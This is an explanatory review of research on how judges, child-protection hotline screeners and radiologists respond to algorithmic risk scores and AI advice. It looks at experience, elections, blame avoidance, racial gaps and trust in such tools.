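Junior screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely than senior screeners' did. The estimates in the fourth row control for the month, the supervisor and the recorded details of the referral. They add up to a rise of about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors as the score goes from 1 to 20.

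Seniors were also more likely than juniors to screen in a similar referral for investigation, by about 10 percentage points at a score of 1, 6 points at a score of 13 and 4 points at a score of 20. Most of the difference in how closely the two groups followed the score therefore came from seniors investigating more of the families the tool rated as low-risk, the equivalent of harsh overrides in bail decisions.

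The finding about tracking is fragile, because the difference between seniors and juniors is a little over twice its standard error and is based on 27 people. Temporary staff's decisions also tracked the score about as loosely as the seniors' did, which doesn't fit the idea that inexperience makes people follow the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may rely on their own judgement while temporary staff may see the tool too rarely to get used to it, but could not test this.

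The study also has no unscored referrals for comparison, so close agreement with the tool's scores is weaker evidence than a change in decisions in response to them. Junior screeners may have relied on the tool more, or their own reading of the records may have led them to similar conclusions.

A system fault provided a better test of whether veterans can spot a bad score. Until February 2019, the fault made the tool misread some of its inputs, often by treating a real count, such as a number of past events, as zero. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed score and the one the tool should have produced for 14,475 referrals.

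Screeners were considerably more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. All three groups did this to the same extent, as the last row of the table shows for referrals outside the mandatory rule (p = 0.91 for a difference between them). No group reliably adjusted when the score was too high. The similarity between the groups is evidence against the idea that only veterans learn where a tool fails. But the missing facts were in the database, so the test measured whether screeners checked the records. It provides little evidence about the intuition a judge might develop over many years of hearings.

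The study has two other limits. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give more complex cases to more experienced screeners. The tool's average risk scores were nearly the same for all groups, but supervisors may notice things that the tool doesn't. The study also has no good measure of what happened to the children, so it cannot show whether the seniors' extra investigations protected them.

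Following an algorithm's score closely may not be the right goal. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, harm to children fell when workers had access to an algorithm, although they did not intervene more often with the children it scored as high-risk. The workers' discussions shifted toward topics that complemented the tool's inputs. A researcher who measured only how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the workers were ignoring it.

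### Years of service and years before the tool

The "senior" screeners in the hotline study had not necessarily served for long. The 11 of them handled an average of about 340 of the study's referrals each year, so 300 referrals before the tool arrived may represent less than a year's work. They had all, however, learned to make the decision without a score.

Long service on the bench and experience of judging before the tool was introduced have different implications for courts. Suppose a court adopts a risk assessment in 2020, and a researcher compares three judges in 2026.

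| | Appointed | Years of service | Years with the tool | Years before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 2005 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| Judge Q | 2019 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Judge R | 2021 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under the hotline definition, P and Q could both be senior and R would be junior, although Q has far more in common with R. If long service makes judges discount advice, P should differ from Q and R, and the resistance would return with every generation. If judges discount advice because they learned the job without the tool, P and Q should both differ from R, and the resistance would disappear as the older judges retired.

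Cheng and Chouldechova recommend splitting experience into years with the tool and years without it. They expect the two to have opposite effects, because earlier research links expertise in a subject with less use of algorithmic advice, and experience of such advice with more. *Judging AI*, a study of judges' attitudes, examines whether familiarity with AI outside work predicts their willingness to adopt it.

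The evidence does not suggest that people follow a tool more after years of using it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), another large American study, covers about 130,000 observations from child protection screening, where a technical constraint gave workers access to the tool's predictions in only some cases. The tool had modest effects, which faded over time. The sentencing study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, in which the influence of recommendations also fell over time, concerns a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003.

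A tool's influence could fade because users learn its weaknesses, because its novelty wears off, or because managers lose interest. Trends in influence do not show how individual users changed, because the people doing the job in later years may not be the ones who started with the tool.

### Whether experienced judges read risk better

If experienced judges are right to discount advice, they should be better at judging risk themselves. Ash and Marangon looked for signs of this in about 900,000 criminal cases involving Black and white defendants in Wisconsin between 2005 and 2017, and had data on 564 judges. Most Wisconsin courts assign cases to judges at random or nearly so, and Ash and Marangon compared judges within the same county and year.

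The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, using gender, type of offence, criminal history, age at judgment and age at first offence. They used its scores to check whether judges jailed riskier people more often. The judges never saw the scores, so the study measures how they assess cases without algorithmic advice.

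More experienced judges' decisions followed defendants' risk scores slightly more closely. When a defendant's risk score was one standard deviation higher, judges with more than the median experience were 4.1 percentage points more likely to impose jail, compared with 3.5 points for judges with less. The gap of 0.6 points has a standard error of 0.2, and it was about 0.5 points when the researchers added more controls. It is small relative to the overall jail rate of 39%.

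Ash and Marangon interpret the steeper slope as a sign of better information, as their model predicts. But their measure uses only recorded facts, so a judge who came to rely more on criminal history and ignored everything else would produce the same steeper slope. They did not compare how often people released by experienced and inexperienced judges reoffended, which would test accuracy more directly.

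Their measure of experience is also rough. They counted the years since a judge first appeared in the data, and the cases they studied began in 2005. If the count starts there too, a judge appointed in 1985 and one appointed in 2005 look equally experienced. Wisconsin courts also started using COMPAS, the commercial risk assessment, in 2012, so in later cases some judges may have seen a real score that resembled the yardstick. The study's main results held when the researchers used only earlier cases, but those results concern race rather than experience.

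The decisions of experienced judges in Wisconsin matched a risk score more closely, while those of experienced hotline screeners matched one less closely. These results seem to conflict, but the screeners saw the score and the judges did not. Better information brings a person's decisions closer to any decent score, because both track the same risk, while relying less on advice moves decisions away from it. The overall result depends on which effect is stronger, so neither study alone can show how much weight veterans give to advice.

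In both studies, though, the more experienced group tended toward the more severe decision. In Wisconsin, judges with above-median experience were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to impose jail on a defendant of average risk, although the difference was no longer statistically significant with the full set of controls. If this pattern holds for bail judges, veterans will override the tool toward harsher decisions more often than newcomers, even if they trust it just as much.

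### Anchors

Algorithmic advice can influence judges who don't trust it. In psychology, an anchor is a starting number that pulls people's estimates toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. A recommended sentence of 12 months could therefore shorten the sentence imposed by a judge who thinks the tool is worthless. If experienced professionals resist anchors, experienced judges should be less affected by the recommended number.

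In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of the experimental research, Engel (2022) reports that when judges have to settle on a quantity without exact information, any number they compare it with affects their answer. Lawyers can exploit this by naming a figure that suits their side. Even judges on specialised panels make the usual errors of judgement within their own field.

Engel's survey refers to a 2021 meta-analysis of anchoring by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues, but contains no direct comparison of judges and students on the same anchoring task. It therefore supports the claim that judges are not immune to anchoring, but leaves open whether they are more resistant than students. Where Engel does report comparisons between professionals and others, the professionals' advantage is often small. Judges were not much better than jurors at disregarding potentially biasing information that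 one side had introduced on purpose, and both novices and experts were poor at detecting when a witness was lying. The finding on lying casts doubt on one kind of private information, a judge's impression of whether a defendant is sincere.

Engel also describes a natural experiment from Maryland that comes closer to algorithmic advice. Shawn Bushway and colleagues found that judges had received mistaken sentencing guideline information in about 10% of cases. Judges readily accepted mistakes that pointed to a lower sentence, especially for violent crimes. They used their discretion to correct mistakes that pointed to a higher one, but only partly. The mistakes therefore influenced real sentences by working judges, although the guideline numbers, unlike a pure anchor, carried official authority.

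The hotline screeners did the opposite, compensating when the score was too low and barely reacting when it was too high. One plausible explanation is that people check advice more carefully when following it could lead to the mistake they fear most, which for a hotline screener is leaving a child in danger. If so, how well professionals catch errors depends partly on their aims, and more experience would not necessarily help.

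Most experiments on judges can't show more about experience because researchers designed them to measure the average response. Engel recommends testing whether groups of judges react differently, including those with and without expertise in the field.

### Radiologists

Medical studies have larger samples and, unlike research on the courts, an accepted standard for the right answer. Because the profession and the task are different, they can only suggest what might happen with judges. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a systematic review from 2021, found mixed early results, with some studies reporting larger gains for less experienced physicians and others for more experienced ones. In one of these studies, less experienced physicians were more likely to accept the AI's advice. Participants were generally no more averse to advice from AI than to advice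 from people, and the reviewers suggest that the radiologists did not improve because they were confident in their own abilities.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They had 140 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system, and measured the error of each estimate on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error varied widely, from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3.

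Experience did not explain the variation. The researchers combined three characteristics to predict who would gain: having more or less than six years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before. The half predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that improved by 0.47 points from one that got worse by 0.36.

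Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when the researchers measured unaided skill and benefit on the same cases, but the link was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. The apparent pattern came from reversion to the mean. Someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will usually do better on the next attempt, with or without help. Anyone who sorts judges by their unaided decisions and then looks at who improves with a tool faces the same problem.

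Later studies have tended to find that beginners gain at least as much. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, also from 2024, 111 radiologists scored X-rays without AI and then a second set with it. Average scores rose by 20 points for junior doctors, 25 for intermediate and 17 for senior ones, from just under 600 in each group. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, from the same year, radiologists with little experience had the greatest increases in correct diagnoses, but the overall gain, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant.

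*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (October 2025) found the clearest advantage for juniors. Eighteen readers, ranging from board-certified radiologists to junior radiographers, looked for collapsed lungs on 125 X-rays, once without AI and once with it, a month apart. All six groups improved, the junior readers most, and the gaps between most of the groups narrowed. However, each group had only three readers, and they saw the same images twice.

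Juniors may have gained so much there because the advice was so good. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.965, so a beginner could improve simply by copying it. Copying a pretrial risk assessment, which predicts far less well, would help a new judge much less, and might hurt one who had good private information. Yu and colleagues also found that the AI's accuracy mattered more than who was using it. Predictions that were off by less than 20 points reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, while the few that were off by more than 80 increased them by almost 17. A finding that beginners gain most from an excellent tool therefore shouldn't be applied to the courts.

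### Age, cohort, cases and who stays

The effect of experience would be hard to isolate even in a large study of judges, because experienced judges differ from new ones in other ways. They are usually older, and age itself may affect how people respond to a computer's advice. Researchers can separate age from experience only if the sample includes enough people who became judges late in life. Earlier careers complicate the comparison further. Among the 62 bail judges, former police officers did worse relative to the tool than their colleagues did, and a new judge with 25 years in the police still counts as a beginner.

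Judges appointed in the same period also have similar legal training and ideas about punishment. In a single year's data, a judge's years of service determine the year of appointment, so a difference between veterans and newcomers could come from time on the bench or from a lasting difference between generations. Following the same judges for several years helps separate the two, but the law, the caseload and the tool may change over those years too.

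New and experienced judges may also hear different cases, because random assignment within a court often has exceptions. Ash and Marangon note that new judges may not hear the most serious cases, and that in Wisconsin's larger counties judges rotate between divisions every two to four years. Repeat offenders there usually return to the same judge if that judge is still in office. A long-serving judge is therefore more likely to have seen the defendant before, and people with long records score as high-risk. This alone could make experienced judges look better at recognising risk.

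Finally, the veterans in any sample are only those who stayed. Suppose a court appoints ten judges, five who move 20% of the way toward the tool's advice and five who move 60%. The average weight of advice is 0.40. If three of the judges who follow the tool more closely leave for other jobs, the average among the remaining seven falls to 0.31. Experience would seem to have made judges more sceptical, even though none of them changed. The same could be true of the hotline's 11 senior screeners, who remained in a field with high turnover.

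An experiment can solve part of this problem by randomly choosing which judges or cases receive advice. In the largest recent one with sitting judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to have access to an AI assistant or not, with different kinds of training. The assistant helps with judges' work in general, so the trial tests how judges adopt AI more than how they respond to a risk score, and its main comparison concerns training.

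Randomly giving judges access to the assistant would show how much it changes the work of long-serving judges and of new ones. It could not show that length of service caused any difference between the two groups, because researchers cannot randomly assign experience. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect would also take about four times as many judges as detecting the average effect itself, because the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average when half the sample is experienced.

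## Political attitudes, elections and aims in punishment

Judges may respond differently to the same advice because they fear different mistakes or want punishment to achieve different things. Political attitudes are a likely source of these differences, especially in the United States, where most state judges face elections.

Politics could affect how a judge responds to algorithmic advice in three ways. It could determine which error the judge fears more, releasing someone who commits a crime or detaining someone who would have behaved well. It could shape the judge's opinion of the tool, if one side of politics distrusts algorithms more than the other. It could also make a judge of any party who faces re-election worry that voters will punish a release that goes wrong. Each of these should produce a different pattern of overrides.

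| Route | Advice to detain | Advice to release | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fears a bad release | Follows it more | Overrides it more | Years |
| Judge distrusts the tool | Overrides it more | Overrides it more | Years |
| Judge faces re-election | Follows it more | Overrides it more | Until the vote |

The effect of re-election concerns on judges' response to algorithmic advice has been tested most directly. Studies in Kentucky and Virginia are relevant to the fear of error, but they recorded how judges used the advice, not their political beliefs. The evidence here on distrust of the tool comes mostly from studies of the public.

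### Ideology without an algorithm

*Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, provides a baseline for the effect of judges' political ideology on their rulings. In 25 experiments, more than 2,200 judges decided hypothetical bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases. Overall, ideology had either no effect or an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

A quarter of a standard deviation is small. If the sentences judges gave the same defendant had a standard deviation of 12 months, the two political camps would differ by 3 months on average. A typical judge from the harsher camp would be harsher than about 60% of the other camp, compared with 50% if the camps did not differ. Knowing a judge's politics would therefore help little in predicting the sentence.

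If politics changes rulings this little, its effect on how judges use advice may also be small, and harder to detect. Among the 62 bail judges, party registration was not significantly linked to skill, though the estimate was imprecise. Politics could affect judges' use of advice more than their rulings if the tools became a partisan issue. In Congress, at least, members of both parties have supported proposals to expand sentencing algorithms.

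Hypothetical cases may also understate the effect of politics, because they lack the victims, press coverage and voters that put pressure on elected judges.

### Judges facing re-election

About 87% of the roughly 10,000 trial and appellate judges in American state courts face voters at some point, according to the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government. Some run against opponents, and others stand in a retention election, in which voters choose only whether to keep them.

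The prospect of losing office affects judges' votes even when they have no algorithm to consult. In New York, intermediate appellate justices depend on the governor for reappointment. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (2021) examined about 38,000 opinions from 2003 to 2017 and found that these justices were 1.6 percentage points less likely to vote for defendants in the year before reappointment and 1.8 points less likely in the reappointment year.

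Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested whether elections change how bail judges use algorithmic advice. Their data cover 55 judges and 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. They compared how decisions changed in the quarters around the 2017 vote for the 17 judges who were up for re-election and the 38 who were not. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected all the judges at once, such as a rise in crime.

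Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

This is better evidence than a comparison of Republican and Democratic judges, because the calendar decides when an election falls, and the same judges appear before, during and after it. The two groups also heard very similar cases. In both, the tool recommended detention in 20% of cases, and 43% of defendants faced a felony charge. Over the whole period, both groups overrode the tool in 23% of cases, so the averages alone don't show the effect.

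Judges followed the advice more before the vote but not after it, which fits a temporary fear of releasing someone who then commits a crime better than it fits growing trust in the tool. That fear makes a judge agree with advice to detain, whether or not the advice is good. Angelova and colleagues conclude that competitive partisan elections don't lead judges to use predictive algorithms more effectively.

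The finding on misconduct is weaker than the finding on detention. If judges detained 10 percentage points more of the defendants whom the tool advised detaining, who are a fifth of all cases, they would detain 2 more people in every 100. Even if half of those extra detainees would otherwise have missed court or faced a new arrest, misconduct would fall by only 1 case in 100, which is hard to detect with 17 judges over a few months.

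### Cover against blame in Kentucky

Albright suggests, based on a natural experiment in Kentucky, that a recommendation shields judges from blame. Judges there had a risk assessment before they had recommendations.

Judges in Kentucky usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court officer calls the judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. In early 2011 the officer could also report whether a 12-question checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. Scores ranged from 0 to 24, and 14 or more meant high risk.

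House Bill 463, a new state law, took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those rated high risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could still override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The recommendation was a policy choice. About 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate, but judges had been sparing only 32% from money bail. To match what judges were already doing, legislators would have had to draw the line at a score of 4 instead of 14.

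In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected blame from each choice. Money bail may leave the defendant in jail, which has some cost to the judge. Release without money bail risks visible misconduct, which costs the judge more. The judge should release when the risk of misconduct is no higher than a threshold:

τ = (chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention) / cost of misconduct after release

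This threshold is like the one in the earlier model of bail decisions, but its level depends on blame. Suppose half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and the judge thinks a release that goes wrong is five times as bad as a detention. The threshold is 0.5 × 1 / 5, or 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for misconduct, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

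The model makes the theory testable. If recommendations matter only because they give judges information about risk, the law should have had no effect, because judges already had access to the ratings. If recommendations reduce blame, lenient decisions should have become more common, but only for defendants with low or moderate ratings.

In more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting level of 31%.

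Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, whose scores were nearly the same. Before the law, those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the two groups had different labels. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, and equals about 40% of the 16% rate just above the cut-off.

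The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which they had previously been free to ignore. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives the figure of 30–40%. The estimates for the period before the law are noisy because they come from less than three months of cases.

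Another check avoids the problem of the ratings. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so a "low risk" label gave the judge no new information. Their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing anyone's view of the risk, though weaker evidence about why. The test rules out an explanation based only on information, but several others would produce the same rise. Judges may have felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept a recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it.

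The evidence of blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites reports that New York judges told courts they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median Kentucky judge still overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Releases rose less than lenient bail did, probably because some defendants who received lenient bail would otherwise have paid bail and gone home anyway.

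### Whether the public shifts the blame

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) found that the public blamed judges no less for mistakes that followed an algorithm's advice, and no more for mistakes that went against it. These results suggest that a recommendation does not protect judges from public blame.

In their first experiment, about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The researchers randomly varied whether the judge had decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and whether the judge had followed the advice. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

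Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had received advice. Blame was 0.09 higher when the judge followed an algorithm that recommended probation than when the judge decided alone, and about 0.06 higher when the judge ignored an algorithm that recommended jail. The difference between following and ignoring the algorithm was not significant, and neither was the difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it was wrong, but they did not blame the judge less as a result.

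A second experiment, with 1,423 people, compared a judge who decided alone with judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. The differences went in the same direction as in the first experiment but were smaller and no longer significant. Advice probably made little difference to blame, and the results do not support the idea that it protects judges.

When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than people with the least. People who identified more strongly with the Republican Party also blamed the judge somewhat more when the judge consulted an algorithm, whether or not the judge followed it. This looks more like disapproval of using the tool than a view about when judges should follow it. These were voters, though, and Republican judges may not share their attitude.

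The survey results and the Kentucky results can both be right, because judges respond to the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Judges may also worry less about the average voter than about a newspaper, an election opponent or a senior colleague. In addition, the Kentucky recommendation came from a state law, which gives judges more protection from blame than an algorithm's advice does.

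Ozer and colleagues tested only wrongful release, because nobody finds out that a defendant was jailed needlessly. This is one reason detention appeals to a judge who worries about blame.

### Which Kentucky judges responded

An earlier version of the Kentucky study, from March 2024, includes a direct test, rare in this field, of which judges responded more to algorithmic advice. Albright estimated how much each judge's rate of lenient bail changed after the law, for judges with at least 50 decisions both before and after it. She had background information on 94 of them.

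The table gives the estimated difference in a judge's response to the recommendation, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The average response was about 15 points.

| Characteristic | Difference in response |
|---|---|
| Ten more years as a judge | −2 (2) |
| Female judge | −1.5 (2.7) |
| Black judge | +5.7 (7.3) |
| Faced an opponent in the 2010 election | −3.3 (3.4) |
| 10 points more Black defendants in the judge's caseload | −3.2 (1.6) |

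None of the judges' characteristics had a significant effect on their response to advice. Evidence from courts on whether experienced judges resist advice is scarce. This result weakly suggests that they do, but the data are compatible with anything from about 6 points less response to 2 points more for each extra decade of experience. Judges who had faced an election opponent did not respond significantly more or less than the others. Fear of voters could push them either way, since it makes the cover that advice provides more valuable but also makes release more frightening.

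Only the makeup of a judge's caseload stood out. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, which produced a racial gap. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate ratings avoided money bail about equally often. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis let the law's effect vary by judge, the difference between Black and white defendants shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black. Judges in nearly all-white counties followed the recommendation more, so defendants there often benefited most. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect a recommendation to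 protect them less from political criticism.

This explanation is uncertain. The link between caseload and response was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county was rural. The April 2025 version of the study also omits the analysis by race and the table of judges' characteristics. Albright says Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law reached a similar conclusion about racial gaps, so the 2024 draft is not the only evidence for the finding. But both studies concern one law in one state.

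### What Virginia's judges wanted from a sentence

Sentencing judges may consider what an offender deserves as well as the risk the offender poses, so they have more reasons than bail judges to override a tool.

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended diverting offenders with low scores from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggested that the judges had other aims. The study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

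*Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of immigration detention, cites the Virginia research, in which judges rejected 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. The detention study itself found that American immigration officers almost never rejected a tool's advice to detain, perhaps because they had less independence than judges.

Virginia's judges were about twice as likely to override the score to be harsher as to be more lenient, which would be expected if they feared releasing someone who then reoffended. But some of those who ignored the score may have known little about it, and the judges leaned toward leniency with young offenders.

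The online appendix to the Stevenson and Doleac study compares offenders who had the same risk score and guideline sentence and appeared before the same judge. Young offenders got sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders did. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and Black offenders' sentences were about 13% longer than other offenders'. Details missing from the data may explain part of these differences.

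Leniency toward the young conflicts with risk assessment. Most tools give young people higher scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. Courts, however, have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they hold young people less responsible for what they do.

Leniency toward younger defendants can look like a prediction error. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 40% risk of reoffending and a 45-year-old has a 25% risk. A judge who jails only the 45-year-old, because she considers his crime more blameworthy, may have estimated both risks correctly. A comparison of reoffending rates would still count her decision as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac argue that, for this reason, earlier research may have exaggerated judges' prediction errors.

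Their 2019 working paper estimates how far judges resisted the tool's recommendations, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Introducing the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. Young offenders' sentences lengthened by 12% relative to those of older offenders, compared with 53% under full compliance. Judges therefore moved about a quarter of the way to full compliance, which is similar to the response in Dane County.

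Whether judges should have followed the advice more closely depends on the aim of punishment. In the published simulations, strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. The estimates vary with what counts as following the advice. If every low-risk offender had gone free, incarceration would have fallen by 19 points. In another simulation, in which some low-risk offenders got 12 months in jail instead of prison, incarceration rose by 5 points.

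Compliance might not have prevented much crime either, because the tool predicted poorly, with an AUC of only 0.58. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs and reached only 0.59, partly because the offenders were so similar to each other. After the tool was introduced, the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to offenders who got no score (standard error 0.5), a change that could be due to chance.

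The tool's influence also varied from judge to judge. In the 2019 version, offenders who narrowly qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it. Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison for individual judges to find those who responded most. Among these judges, racial disparities grew after the tool was introduced, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because the judges were more lenient to white offenders with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no such change statewide.

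Racial gaps grew in Virginia among the judges who followed the tool most, and in Kentucky because some judges followed it less. Kentucky's recommendation could only favour the defendant, so Black defendants lost out where judges ignored it. Virginia's scores could count against an offender, so Black offenders lost out where judges followed them. Encouraging judges to follow a tool more closely can therefore widen or narrow racial gaps, depending on what it recommends and for whom.

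A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders gives some support to the idea of political cover. Officials designed it to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, and it gave no official reason to shorten anyone's, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made judges feel safer about leniency. In interviews, many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. They call this one possible explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack adverts in the 1980s, but did not test it.

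### Poor and affluent defendants

Judges may also draw different conclusions from the same score depending on the defendant. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2019), which Albright cites, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

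One possible explanation is that judges treat poverty as a reason for mercy when they are thinking about blame, and as a sign of danger when a score directs their attention to risk. Virginia's records only partly fit this explanation, because judges there saw a risk score and still gave unemployed offenders sentences about 7% shorter than employed offenders with the same score. In real sentencing, a lawyer can argue that hardship reduces blame, but judges reading a written vignette hear no such argument.

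## Trust in the tool and familiarity with it

Judges with the same aims may still respond differently to a tool because they have different opinions of it. Researchers usually measure these opinions with questionnaires, which are cheap and can reach hundreds of working judges. Matching each judge's opinions to their decisions is much harder, so there is far more evidence about what judges think of algorithmic advice than about whether those opinions change their decisions.

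### Four attitudes

Familiarity is how much a judge knows about a tool or has used it. Trust is the judge's readiness to rely on the tool when a mistake would matter. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the tool would help the judge do the job better, and willingness to adopt is a stated intention to use it. In the technology acceptance model, a standard theory in research on new software, people who find a tool useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, which leads to use.

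A judge can have one of these attitudes without the others. A judge may believe a risk score is accurate but see no use for it because the case file already contains the same facts. Another may distrust a tool because they know exactly how it works.

Survey questions often blur these differences. *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools* (Fine, Le and Miller, 2023) analysed 381 judges' answers on whether AI "holds promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions". A judge who says yes may trust AI, expect it to be useful, or have a low opinion of other judges.

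All four attitudes also differ from responsiveness, since even a judge who trusts the tool completely might have reached the same decisions without it.

### Presenting AI as support for the judge's role

Anna Fine's *Judging AI* (2025) tested whether the way AI is presented affects judges' opinions of it. Fine recruited 317 judges, with an average age of 60, through the National Judicial College, an American organisation that trains judges. Each judge read one of three randomly assigned messages. One presented AI as enhancing the judge's professional role, one stressed efficiency and one was neutral. The experiment drew on social identity theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on the groups they belong to. Judges may therefore welcome a tool that seems to support their role and resist one that seems to threaten it.

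Judges who read the message about their role reported more trust in AI, thought it more useful and were more willing to adopt it. Which message judges read explained 2% of the variation in their answers on trust, 6% on perceived usefulness and 4% on willingness to adopt (eta squared of .02, .06 and .04). By a common convention, an eta squared of .01 is a small effect, .06 a medium one and .14 a large one.

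Assuming the efficiency message and the neutral message had the same effect, a randomly chosen judge who read the role message would trust AI more than a randomly chosen judge from the other groups about 58% of the time, and would rate it more useful about 65% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the role message made no difference.

Trust, the attitude closest to relying on advice in a real case, changed least. With 317 judges in three groups, an eta squared of .02 is also about the smallest effect that would be statistically significant on a standard test.

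Experience with AI predicted judges' attitudes better than anything else the study measured, with a beta of .37 for willingness to adopt AI and .10 for trust in it. A beta of .37 usually means that a judge with experience one standard deviation above average, other predictors being equal, is 0.37 standard deviations above average in willingness to adopt. Such a judge would be more willing than about 64% of judges and more trusting than about 54%.

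The beta for trust has a p-value below .001, which is surprisingly low for such a weak link among 317 people. The analysis may have counted each judge's answers about eight legal settings separately, or the betas may not be on the usual scale, so the comparison between .37 and .10 is only rough.

The messages were randomly assigned, but judges' experience with AI was not. A judge who enjoys new technology will probably try AI early and also support using it in court, so the link does not show that using AI makes judges more willing to adopt it. Deliberately changing judges' experience would give better evidence, and judges' attitudes did shift after training in the Pakistani trial.

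Judges in the experiment trusted AI more for research and education than for sentencing, bail or parole. Those who thought AI could be procedurally fair also tended to see it as more legitimate, trust it more and be more willing to adopt it. But the judges answered all these questions in one survey, so we can't tell from their answers which attitude came first. In their written comments, many saw AI as useful for legal research and managing caseloads, while others worried about bias, ethical oversight and the loss of judicial discretion.

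### How many judges use AI

If experience with AI makes judges more open to it, openness should grow as more of them use it. The best figures for American federal judges come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they sent a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the main federal courts below the Supreme Court. Of the 112 who replied, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Judges used AI mainly for legal research and preferred products built for lawyers to general chatbots.

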